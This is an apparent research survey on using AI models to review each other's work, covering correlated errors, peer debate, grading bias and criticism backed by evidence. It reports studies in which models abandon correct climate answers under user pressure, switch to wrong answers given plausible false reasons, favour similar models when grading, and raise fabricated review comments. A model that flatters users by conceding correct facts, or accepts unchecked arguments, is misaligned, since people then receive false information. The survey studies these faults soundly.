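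The two remaining runs of same-conversation review also gave conflicting results. A fresh session scored well above same-conversation review in the first run, 37.2% to 25.7%, but below it in the second, 25.0% to 28.6%. A fresh session still clearly beat a second review within the original conversation, which scored 21.7%. In a separate experiment, Song found that repeated rounds added false alarms.

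Even the 1.5-point difference may not come from the fresh start, because the fresh reviewer also did not see the user's original request. When Song gave a fresh session both the request and the work, it scored 23.8%, lower than the fresh session that saw only the work, though the difference was not quite significant. Perhaps a reviewer that has the request focuses on checking the work against it and overlooks other errors.

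The choice of model can matter much more than any of this. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, then asked four models to review them. The weakest model detected 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest 60.5%.

With a gap that large, a good reviewer gains little from a weak partner, however different it is. If the two models' misses were independent, together they would still miss about 33% of the flaws. Two sessions of the strongest model would do at least as well unless the correlation between their misses was above 0.72, which is well above what Song's figures imply for two sessions of Claude.

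Models can also disagree because some are stricter than others. Hamroun had the same four models review the articles as published, without planted flaws. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so disagreement between these two mostly reflects the second model's harshness.

A model may fix more of another model's mistakes because it has different blind spots or because it is a better reviewer. To tell these apart, each model should review both its own work and the other's, as in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues. Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's wrong programs than GPT-5.5 did. If different blind spots were the reason, GPT-5.5 should also have fixed more of Claude's wrong programs than Claude did, but it fixed the same number. This fits better with Claude being the stronger reviewer, although Claude wrote too few wrong programs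 for the result to be conclusive.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Song's study involved only a few reviewers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed several hundred models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

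This matters for a reviewer that solves the question itself and objects if its answer differs from the writer's. When both models are wrong but disagree, the reviewer at least raises an objection, and somebody may look again. When they share the same wrong answer, the reviewer approves it. At the HELM average, that would happen in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. (This figure cannot serve as *c* in the formula above, because it does not tell us how often two models are wrong on the same question.)

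The gap between 33% and 60% does not have to come from shared training, because random choice is a fairly weak baseline. The wrong options in a good test are plausible, and some mislead nearly everyone. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will also agree on the "wrong" option because it is right.

Choosing models from different companies helped, but only a little on HELM, where two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 points more often than two similarly accurate models from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect there. According to the regression, when two models from different companies were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if each was one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by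 only 5 points, while a shared company raised it by 6.6 and a shared architecture by 7.6.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Someone who paired these two models expecting different mistakes would have gained almost nothing.

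Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. Each grader marked an answer as correct if it matched the grader's own, so it overrated weaker models by accepting errors it shared with them. It also underrated stronger models, because it rejected their right answers whenever its own were wrong. A reviewer that relies on its own solution can make both mistakes, and a writer that follows the reviewer's advice may turn right answers into wrong ones.

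Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in models that graded written answers. They first needed a fair measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors were unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

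similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The measure is 0 for models that agree only as much as their accuracy implies, and it rises toward 1 as they agree more. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option.

Across nine graders and 39 models, Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B graded Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%. They also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

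Zinner (2026) interprets such numbers differently in a smaller, self-published study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* Zinner applied Goel and colleagues' measure to 27,842 questions and found a median similarity of 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for each question's difficulty, the median correlation between models was −0.018, or practically zero. So models may often fail together just because some questions are hard, as in the example above with easy and hard errors. In a separate test with ten models, a small positive correlation remained between models from different families.

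Adjusting for question difficulty doesn't rule out shared blind spots. These adjustments normally estimate difficulty from how many models fail a question, so a question that exploits a weakness common to all models will look difficult. For a user who wants errors caught, it also makes little difference whether shared mistakes come from difficulty or a common weakness. If both models miss the hard questions, the second review adds little where it is most needed.

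*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* gives a small example of models sharing a mistake in their reasoning. Three models each attempted 15 competition-level math problems and then checked one another's solutions. Of their 11 errors, eight came from solutions that hit the length limit before they were finished. In two of the 11, models working separately had reached the same wrong answer through the same invalid step. A model that makes an invalid step in its own solution will probably accept the same step when it reviews another model's.

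### Debates among models with the same error

Shared errors also limit peer debate. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran three debate methods on 13 question sets and inspected 100 of the failures by hand. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced one another's wrong assumption. In another 17, a model gave the right answer during the debate, but the final step did not select it. The rest included cases where models switched from a correct answer to the majority's wrong one, and debates that became repetitive.

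The 65% figure covers only failed debates, so it does not measure how often debate reinforces errors overall. Most of the benchmark's debates were also between copies of one model, which we expect to share the most mistakes.

In a separate test with three small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Li and colleagues compared mixed teams with teams of copies of a single model. They used three debate methods on questions with and without images. In six comparisons, the mixed team beat the best single-model team once, tied once and lost four times. The tie came with Du and colleagues' method on text questions, where both teams scored 72.9% and the worst single-model team scored 63.6%.

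The mixed teams beat the worst single-model team every time, usually by a wide margin. Mixing models is therefore a reasonable precaution when we don't know which model is best for a task, but it offers little when we already know.

### Eight models reviewing conference papers

The largest recent test, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), used far stronger models than these, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. It had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared their reviews with the conferences' own records.

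Individually, the eight models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the humans' scores agreed with one another. But the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans', and all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

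A standard formula helps to explain how eight reviewers can be worth only three. If *n* equally accurate reviewers have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average score is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.25, this comes to 2.9. Adding more models of the same kind would never bring it above 4, because the total approaches 1/*ρ*.

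These results all treat human judgments as the standard, which is open to question. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles were better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid human experts. If so, some weaknesses that the eight models did not mention may not have been important, and some of their shared scoring "errors" may have been better judgments than the humans'.

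Overlap between reviews is easier to interpret, because measuring it doesn't assume that the human reviewers are right. Carnegie Mellon's CMU Paper Reviewer project compared reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with human reviews. The AI reviews overlapped with one another far more than the human reviews did. Together, the three models commented on most of the parts of a paper that humans criticized, but made only about half of the humans' specific criticisms.

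Wei and colleagues also tested whether later stages of review would correct the shared errors. The models read the paper authors' replies and discussed the papers with one another, and then a model acting as area chair weighed the reviews and recommended a decision. The errors persisted through every stage. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings.

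Nine models separately played the role of area chair, and their decisions depended heavily on the reviews they received. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The same nine models made the decisions each time, so the difference comes from the reviews. Newsroom America reports that all nine recommended accepting one rejected paper after reading the AI reviews, while most recommended rejecting it after reading the human ones.

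Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses that the reviews had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both made the reviewers' judgments independent again and improved the panel's scores.

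## Disagreement with reasons and disagreement without them

Two models that make different mistakes will sometimes disagree about an answer. Whether the disagreement improves the answer depends largely on the information they exchange about it.

Suppose a shop raises the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%. Asked for the final price, the writer answers $80 because it treats the two changes as cancelling out. The right answer is $75, because the rise takes the price to $100 and the cut takes off a quarter of that.

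A *bare objection* is a statement that an answer or a criticism is wrong, with no reason that the other side can check. An example is a review that consists only of "This is wrong." It doesn't identify which step the writer should look at. The writer can ignore the objection, solve the problem again from the start, or defer to the reviewer, which still leaves it with no better answer to give.

Now suppose the reviewer writes, "The changes don't cancel, because the rise was a quarter of $80 and the cut is a quarter of the raised price. Work out the raised price and take a quarter off it." The reviewer has identified the wrong step, explained the error and given a way to check it. The writer can do the check in two lines and get $75 without having to trust the reviewer.

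A writer can also object without giving a reason, by answering a criticism with "I disagree, my answer is correct." The reviewer then has nothing to check and has to drop the criticism, repeat it or redo the review. The UT Austin procedure avoids this by requiring a reason.

Reasons matter most when the objection is mistaken. If the writer had answered $75 and the reviewer still responded with "This is wrong," the writer would see the same words as before and couldn't tell whether the objection was sound. If the reviewer also claimed that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out, the writer could work out both prices and see that the claim is false.

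### What a bare objection is worth

An objection given without reasons is still some evidence that an answer is wrong, because a decent reviewer objects to wrong answers more often than to right ones. How informative the objection is depends on how often the writer is right, as with GPT-4o's rejections of programs.

Suppose the writer is right 80% of the time, and the reviewer flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer flags 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones. So 14 of the 30 flagged answers, or 47%, are wrong, and an answer the reviewer objects to is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

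In general, if *a* is the writer's accuracy, *d* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer flags and *s* the share of right answers that it flags, then

share of flagged answers that are wrong = (1 − *a*)*d* / ((1 − *a*)*d* + *as*)

If the reviewer flags only 5% of right answers, it raises 4 false alarms instead of 16, and 14 of the 18 answers it flags (78%) are wrong. The table repeats this calculation for better writers, with the reviewer still flagging 70% of wrong answers.

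| Writer's accuracy | Flagged answers that are wrong, at 20% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 78% |
| 90% | 28% | 61% |
| 95% | 16% | 42% |

In the first case, a writer that always accepts the reviewer's objections loses 16 right answers and gains at most 14, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 78% or lower, and it would do better to ignore the reviewer. With the 5% false-alarm rate, always accepting objections could raise accuracy to 90%, if the writer corrects every wrong answer the reviewer flags. A writer usually doesn't know which kind of reviewer it has.

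Bare objections are still useful. In the first case, the 30 flagged answers contain 14 of the 20 errors, so they are the natural ones to retry or have a person check. But the writer can't tell which 14 are wrong, and a reason could help it do that. If the writer accepted 90% of the sound objections and only 20% of the mistaken ones, it would gain about 13 right answers and lose about 3, ending near 89% accuracy with the same mediocre reviewer. These acceptance rates are made up and fairly optimistic.

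### Giving way to users who object

Models often give in to disagreement when they shouldn't. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate information at COP31. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages. In one experiment, they disputed correct answers that 15 of the models had given to climate questions. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, lists three kinds of pressure: disagreeing, pretending to be an expert and arguing from made-up evidence.

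*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that all 15 models abandoned a significant share of their right answers. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, and about eight in ten concessions came at the first disagreement. The order of Illingworth's list suggests that the first objection gave no reasons. If so, most of these concessions were responses to disagreement alone.

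The odds rarely justify that. Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026) puts the models' accuracy on climate questions in English at about 90%. A user who disputed 70% of such a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones would be correct in only 28% of disputes, and someone who denies established climate science would be correct less often.

The researchers disputed only right answers, so every concession in this experiment was a mistake, and a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the same models also give way when they are wrong, as we want them to.

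The report also doesn't break this experiment down by model, as Illingworth points out, and models may differ a lot. In Illingworth's own tiny test, which covered 27 conversations about three false climate claims, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all kept their answers after the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. A claim of expertise may be a reason to listen, but it contains nothing about the climate that a model could check.

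A model may defer more to a user than to another model reviewing its answer. Models also change some of their answers whenever someone repeats the question, even without an objection, and this explains part of any drop in accuracy after a user objects.

### The same model with and without other models' reasons

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. The copies did not all agree on 1,048 of the questions, and the researchers had complete records for 1,040 of these.

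On these 1,040 questions, each copy reconsidered its first answer in three separate conversations. In the first, it saw only that answer. In the second, it also saw the other four copies' answers, and in the third, it also saw their answers and reasoning. Another model's different answer is much like a bare objection, except that it comes with an alternative.

| What each copy saw | Answers changed | Accuracy of single copies, disputed questions | Accuracy of the majority vote, all 4,900 questions | Tokens per question |
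|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before reconsidering | | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Its own answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Others' answers as well | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Others' answers and reasoning as well | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

When copies of the model reconsidered alone, 37% of the answers changed. Copies changed 2,436 answers after seeing the other copies' answers. In 55% of those cases, the copy had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same one. Without this control, it would be easy to credit the other copies with all 2,436 changes.

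The 37% applies only to questions on which the copies disagreed, where GPT-4o was presumably least certain. In a separate test on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the researchers asked it to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The word "reconsider" nearly doubled the rate of change even though it contains no information about the answer. An objection without reasons probably works partly in the same way.

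Other models behaved differently. On the MMLU-Pro questions where a model's own copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. When Qwen3-Plus could see the other answers, it changed only 48%.

Reading everyone's reasoning did not make the group's final answer more accurate than reconsidering alone. The majority vote was 77.35% accurate in both cases, though reading the reasoning took 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, it corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, so the effects cancelled out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to 0.59 percentage points, so any real gain is probably small.

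We can see why by looking only at copies that kept their first answer when they reconsidered alone. Those that started with a wrong answer, while at least one other copy had the right one, adopted the right answer 33.1% of the time when they saw only answers and 40.4% of the time when they also saw reasoning. Those that started with the right answer switched to another copy's wrong one 24.4% of the time when they saw only answers and 32.1% when they also saw reasoning. All four rates allow for how many other copies agreed with the first answer. Seeing reasoning therefore made GPT-4o about seven or eight percentage points more likely to switch, whether the new answer was right or wrong. If it had been checking the reasoning well, switches to right answers should have increased more than switches to wrong ones.

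Another group of 487 answers supports this. The copy kept these answers when it reviewed them alone and when it saw other answers, and changed them only when it also read the reasoning. Only 146 of the changes corrected a wrong answer, while 166 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

When GPT-4o saw other copies' answers without reasons, its final answer depended heavily on how many of them were right. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that a copy had first answered wrong and varied the answers attributed to four other copies. GPT-4o ended up right in 14% of cases when one of the four answers was right, and in 89% when three were. A model that sees no reasons can still go by how many others give each answer, but that helps only if most of them are right.

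These results all come from copies of one fairly old model in a single round. A different model might find faults in the reasoning that a copy would miss, but Hao and colleagues did not test groups of different models.

### False reasons also persuade

The same researchers then tested how GPT-4o responds when the reasons are bad. It received a question, a right answer labeled as its own earlier one, and a message from one other model that supported a wrong answer. The message took one of four forms:

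- the wrong answer alone
- the wrong answer with an assertion that it was correct
- the wrong answer with a few sentences of empty text, saying for instance that it fits the overall context of the question
- the wrong answer with a plausible but false argument about that particular question.

They gave the same 500 cases to two other models. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

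| Form of the message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and assertion | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and empty text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and plausible false reason | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates are far too high to apply to ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which reading other copies' reasoning seemed to have turned GPT-4o from a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4o's real first answer was right in only 253 of the 500 cases, and in another 193 it was the answer that the message supported. The selection also makes it unfair to compare GPT-4o with the other two models, because Hao and colleagues didn't choose the questions for those models' weaknesses.

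The differences within each column are more informative. Empty text made GPT-4o 13 points more likely to adopt the wrong answer than a mere assertion did, perhaps because anything that looked like an argument could persuade it. But DeepSeek became 12 points less likely to adopt it, and Qwen hardly changed. Even for GPT-4o, the effect was much smaller in another version of the test with different messages, where empty text added only two points to the effect of the answer alone.

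The plausible false reasons were more persuasive than the empty text for all three models, by 9 to 25 points. They were also about 100 tokens longer, so length may account for some of the difference. Still, the finding held in every version of the test that Hao and colleagues ran.

A reason gives the writer something to check, but a writer that doesn't check it may be more easily misled than if it had received only an objection. DeepSeek resisted the wrong answer in 80% of cases when it came without an argument, but in only 63% when it came with one. Requiring a reviewer to explain itself is therefore not enough, because someone also has to test the explanation.

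### What a criticism should contain

The easiest rule to add is an instruction to the model that receives the objection. Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o to change its answer only for a concrete reason, not merely because others had chosen differently. They gave this instruction in the 20% of cases where a switch seemed most likely, based on information available before the exchange. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change.

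The instruction did work in an earlier test, raising accuracy in the riskiest group from 42.5% to 57.1%, but the researchers had used the answer key to include only answers that were initially right. The test therefore left out wrong answers, where stubbornness hurts. In ordinary use, there is no answer key to filter them out.

The copies in this test saw only each other's answers, so they had to find the concrete reason themselves. Requiring the objecting model to give that reason seems more sensible, since it presumably has some basis for objecting.

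Enforcing such a demand requires scoring criticism by its reasons instead of its conclusion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) did this by hand in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* for 951 critiques, mostly on philosophical questions that have no answer key. The raters judged, among other things, how central the attacked point was, how successful the attack was and whether its claims were correct.

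One example is an argument about whether facts alone can imply a moral duty: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques reach the same conclusion, that the argument fails to derive a duty from facts alone, but give different reasons. The first places an "ought" in the first premise, which is a mistake because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The second places it in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three raters gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1.

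So a critique can reach the right conclusion and still get no credit on this scale. An objection without reasons would presumably do no better, since it doesn't attack any particular point.

However, the grader has to notice the bad reason. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 out of 1 for strength and full marks for correctness. This was one of its largest errors on the dataset, and the model is now old, but Cooper and colleagues describe the failure as fairly typical because the model reached its verdict with little reasoning. Adding examples to the prompt led to more careful reasoning and prevented some of these errors.

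In mathematics and programming, a reviewer can often back up a criticism with something a judge can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires every critique to include such evidence, called a witness, which shows the error and can be verified by looking at a small part of the answer. A witness can be a counterexample, a failed test or a wrong step in a calculation. Someone who could never check a whole fifty-page proof can often check one step of it.

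This rule would expose many of the false alarms that Jin and Chen found in code review, where models often alleged a logic error without giving an input on which the program would fail. A reviewer that has to name such an input may find that there isn't one. If it does name one, running the program on that input shows whether it fails, however plausible the reviewer's argument sounds.

Marro and colleagues designed their method to rank models on hard mathematics, not to improve answers. One model writes a question and another answers it. The first can then accept the answer or criticize it, and in the second case the two may discuss the criticism before other models judge it. If the judges are not unanimous, a person decides. The possible verdicts separate several things that "right" and "wrong" would run together:

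| Verdict | Situation | Does the criticism succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Critic wins | The answer has a substantive fault, and the critic identified it | Yes, even if the other model repairs the fault during the discussion |
| Mixed | Some of the critic's claims are right and others wrong | Yes |
| Answer correct | The alleged fault does not exist | No |
| Minor issue | The fault is real but affects only notation or presentation | No |
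| Wrong problem | The answer has a fault, but the critic named a different one | No |
| Unknown | The discussion does not settle the matter | Unresolved |

GPT-3.5's review of its $18 answer to the gift-bag question would have received the "wrong problem" verdict, because the answer was wrong but the review blamed a correct figure. When ranking models, it makes sense to reject such a criticism, since otherwise critics could win by guessing. But a user wants the right number of gift bags, so if a judge finds that both the diagnosis and the answer are wrong, the writer should recheck the answer even though the criticism was rejected.

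In the main experiment, eight models produced 1,819 answers to valid questions. The critics accepted 1,201 of them and challenged 618, and unanimous panels of models upheld 566 of these challenges. This is a much better record than GPT-4o's in code review. But several of the answering models were weak, so there were plenty of real errors to find, and critics could revise a critique up to five times before submitting it. Marro and colleagues also did not run a version without witnesses, so we can't tell how much requiring them contributed to this record.

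An answer that survives may still be wrong. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and found that 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Among the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison can't detect a mistake that both models make.

Discarding every objection that comes without evidence would lose some sound ones, because a reviewer may detect that something is wrong before it can identify what. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) instead tried sending such objections back for evidence during code review.

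In their method, a main agent writes the code, a reviewer comments on it, and a critic examines the review. The reviewer and critic exchange messages until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds, and no agent edits the code during this exchange. All three roles use Claude Sonnet 4.5 in separate calls, so this is same-model review.

At first the critic could only agree or disagree. Qiu and Gill tested this version on 100 real code changes and measured how well the final comments matched those of human reviewers. It scored an F1 of 0.457, below the 0.495 of a single reviewer with no critic.

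A rejection without evidence can keep a real bug out of a review. In one case, the reviewer had approved a change, and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the review omitted the bug. In another case, the critic agreed with several vague concerns from the reviewer and added one of its own. The model that scored the reviews judged three of the five resulting comments to be fabricated.

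Qiu and Gill then gave the critic three options:

1. It can agree, and the reviewer keeps all its findings.
2. It can disagree and cite code that contradicts a finding. The reviewer then has to revise the finding in light of that code.
3. It can raise a concern without such code. The reviewer then has to look for evidence itself, and either cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

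Under the third option, an unsupported objection stays open but does not decide the outcome, and the reviewer cannot dismiss it with just a confident sentence. With these rules, F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. Two independent reviewers without a critic scored 0.503.

This evidence is encouraging but not strong. Qiu and Gill wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same 100 code changes, so they may have fitted the prompt to the test. F1 also measures agreement with the human reviewers, so a correct comment that no human made counts against the method. Their better-known result, a rise from 77% to 87% on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, came from the version with only two options, so it can't be due to the evidence rule.

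Evidence that a fault exists also doesn't show that it should be fixed now. The method solved 75.2% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, against 71.6% for the main agent alone, and used about 4.5 times the tokens. In one case, though, the issue asked only for a new option in a table writer, and the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a separate reading function. The critic did not reject this concern, the main agent changed code unrelated to the request, and the patch failed. The main agent working alone had written a smaller patch that passed. Qiu and Gill suggest adding an explicit check that a criticism falls within the task.

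A reviewer that must always criticize something will raise objections even when nothing is wrong, so both of these methods let the reviewer approve the work. In Adversarial Review, if the reviewer and critic find no flaws on the first pass, the process ends and the code stays as it is.

Neither study tested what happens without this option. The closest evidence, Yang and colleagues' comparison of prompts, suggests that a less demanding request would cause fewer regressions but leave some errors undetected. That can be worthwhile. Suppose letting the reviewer approve answers lowers its false alarms from 20% to 5%, but also lowers the share of wrong answers it flags from 70% to 50%. If the writer is right 80% of the time, then out of 100 answers the reviewer would flag 10 wrong ones and 4 right ones, instead of 14 and 16. Its objections would be correct 71% of the time instead of 47%, though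 it would miss four more errors.

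## Giving way too easily and ignoring sound criticism

In the coat example, a writer gives way too easily if it has correctly answered $75 but switches to $80 because of another model's emphatic claim that the two price changes cancel out. A writer ignores sound criticism if it has answered $80 and keeps that answer even though a reviewer has worked out both prices.

To see how the two faults are related, suppose again that 80 of 100 answers are right and that a reviewer raises 14 sound objections and 16 mistaken ones. Suppose also that the writer finds the right answer whenever it accepts a sound objection.

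| Writer | Sound objections accepted | Mistaken objections accepted | Fixes | Regressions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way easily | 90% | 60% | 12.6 | 9.6 | 83.0% |
| Ignores most criticism | 40% | 10% | 5.6 | 1.6 | 84.0% |
| Tells good objections from bad | 90% | 20% | 12.6 | 3.2 | 89.4% |

The first two writers end up almost equally accurate, for opposite reasons. Telling the first to stand its ground makes it more like the second, because it then accepts fewer objections, both sound and unsound. Telling the second to take criticism seriously has the reverse effect. Neither instruction makes a writer better at judging objections, which the third writer does well. The instruction Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o had the same weakness, since it prevented helpful switches as well as harmful ones.

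Some instructions try to make models more selective about which objections they consider. The debate prompt in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tells each model to work out the key steps again before reading the other answers, and then to consider an objection only if it names a specific step with a wrong number, formula or factual claim. Having a fresh calculation to compare objections with might help a model tell good ones from bad. But like any demand for evidence, this rule will exclude some sound objections, and a false objection can also name a specific step.

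A model *conforms* when it adopts another model's answer because that model stated it, and would have kept its own answer if simply asked again. A model can also drop a right answer for other reasons, and some of the most striking figures on debate reflect those reasons rather than conformity.

### Right answers lost in debate

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the much weaker Mistral 7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, debated for two rounds and voted. The researchers repeated this five times and compared the vote after the debate with a vote on the first answers. The table shows five of the ten groups.

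| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU (57 school and university subjects) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

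On CommonSenseQA, all ten groups were less accurate after debating. Seven of the ten were less accurate on MMLU, and four on GSM8K. A group of three Llamas lost about four points on each test, and replacing one with a Mistral roughly doubled the loss, even though the better model still had the majority. But a weak member doesn't always do this much damage. A group of two GPT-4o-minis and a Mistral lost little accuracy, and the group with one of each model gained on two of the three tests. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since the standard errors are as high as about four points.

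Wynn and colleagues found that models often switched from right to wrong answers after reading other models' reasoning. But a fall in accuracy after debate can have other causes. On CommonSenseQA, which Wynn and colleagues also used, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its own answers, with no other model involved.

A later experiment, *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), included controls for this. It used groups of ten copies of one small model. Each copy answered a question and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, each copy saw the other nine copies' solutions before each revision. In one control it saw only its own previous answer, and in the other it also saw solutions to nine unrelated problems. One of the two tests was GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K's questions with large, unusual ones.

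The worst result came from Ministral 3 8B, which abandoned right answers 70% of the time on GSM-Hard after reading solutions from other copies of itself. The group's accuracy was 20.7% after debate, compared with 48.3% when the copies revised their answers alone.

The copies weren't converging on a shared answer, although this looks like extreme conformity. Only 26.5% of them gave the answer that had been most common in the previous round, and the group agreed less after debate than after revising alone. Reading solutions to unrelated problems also cut accuracy sharply, to 31.3%, so about 17 of the 27.6 points lost could come from having extra text to read, whatever it was about. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this contextual fragility.

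A limit of 350 tokens per answer may have made it worse. On the researchers' other test, a set of hard MMLU questions, the same limit cut off 82.2% of Ministral's final-round debate answers before they reached a conclusion. When they raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the gap between debating and revising alone shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3. They kept the 350-token limit on GSM-Hard, where almost all answers were complete, but the model may have had to shorten its working.

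The 70% isn't typical either. Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 6.9% of its correct answers on GSM-Hard in debate and 6.2% when it revised alone, so debating other copies of itself made almost no difference.

The paper also gives rates of "modal sycophancy" as high as 85.5%. The rate includes every copy whose answer matches the group's most common one, even if the copy had that answer from the start, so a high rate doesn't necessarily show conformity. The 85.5% was for Qwen on the hard MMLU questions, where the copies' agreement was already 87.2% before they had read anything.

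Larger and newer Qwen models changed their answers less often. In the last round on GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 32B abandoned none of its right answers, but no group changed its answer in that round. Debate still finished at 58.6%, compared with 63.0% for revising alone. The problem by then was that groups with a wrong answer kept it. Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode changed only 2% to 6% of its answers per round. On the hard MMLU questions, its changes were mostly for the better, and debate reached 90%, compared with 87% for revising alone. On GSM-Hard, debate was slightly worse. These follow-up tests used only 100 questions each.

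### Persuading a grader that has the answer

Models also give up correct positions even when they have the means to check them. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) asked small models to grade solutions as correct or incorrect, given the question and a reference answer. In the debates, three graders gave separate verdicts, then criticized one another's verdicts and revised their own until they all agreed, for up to five rounds. If they never agreed, the majority decided.

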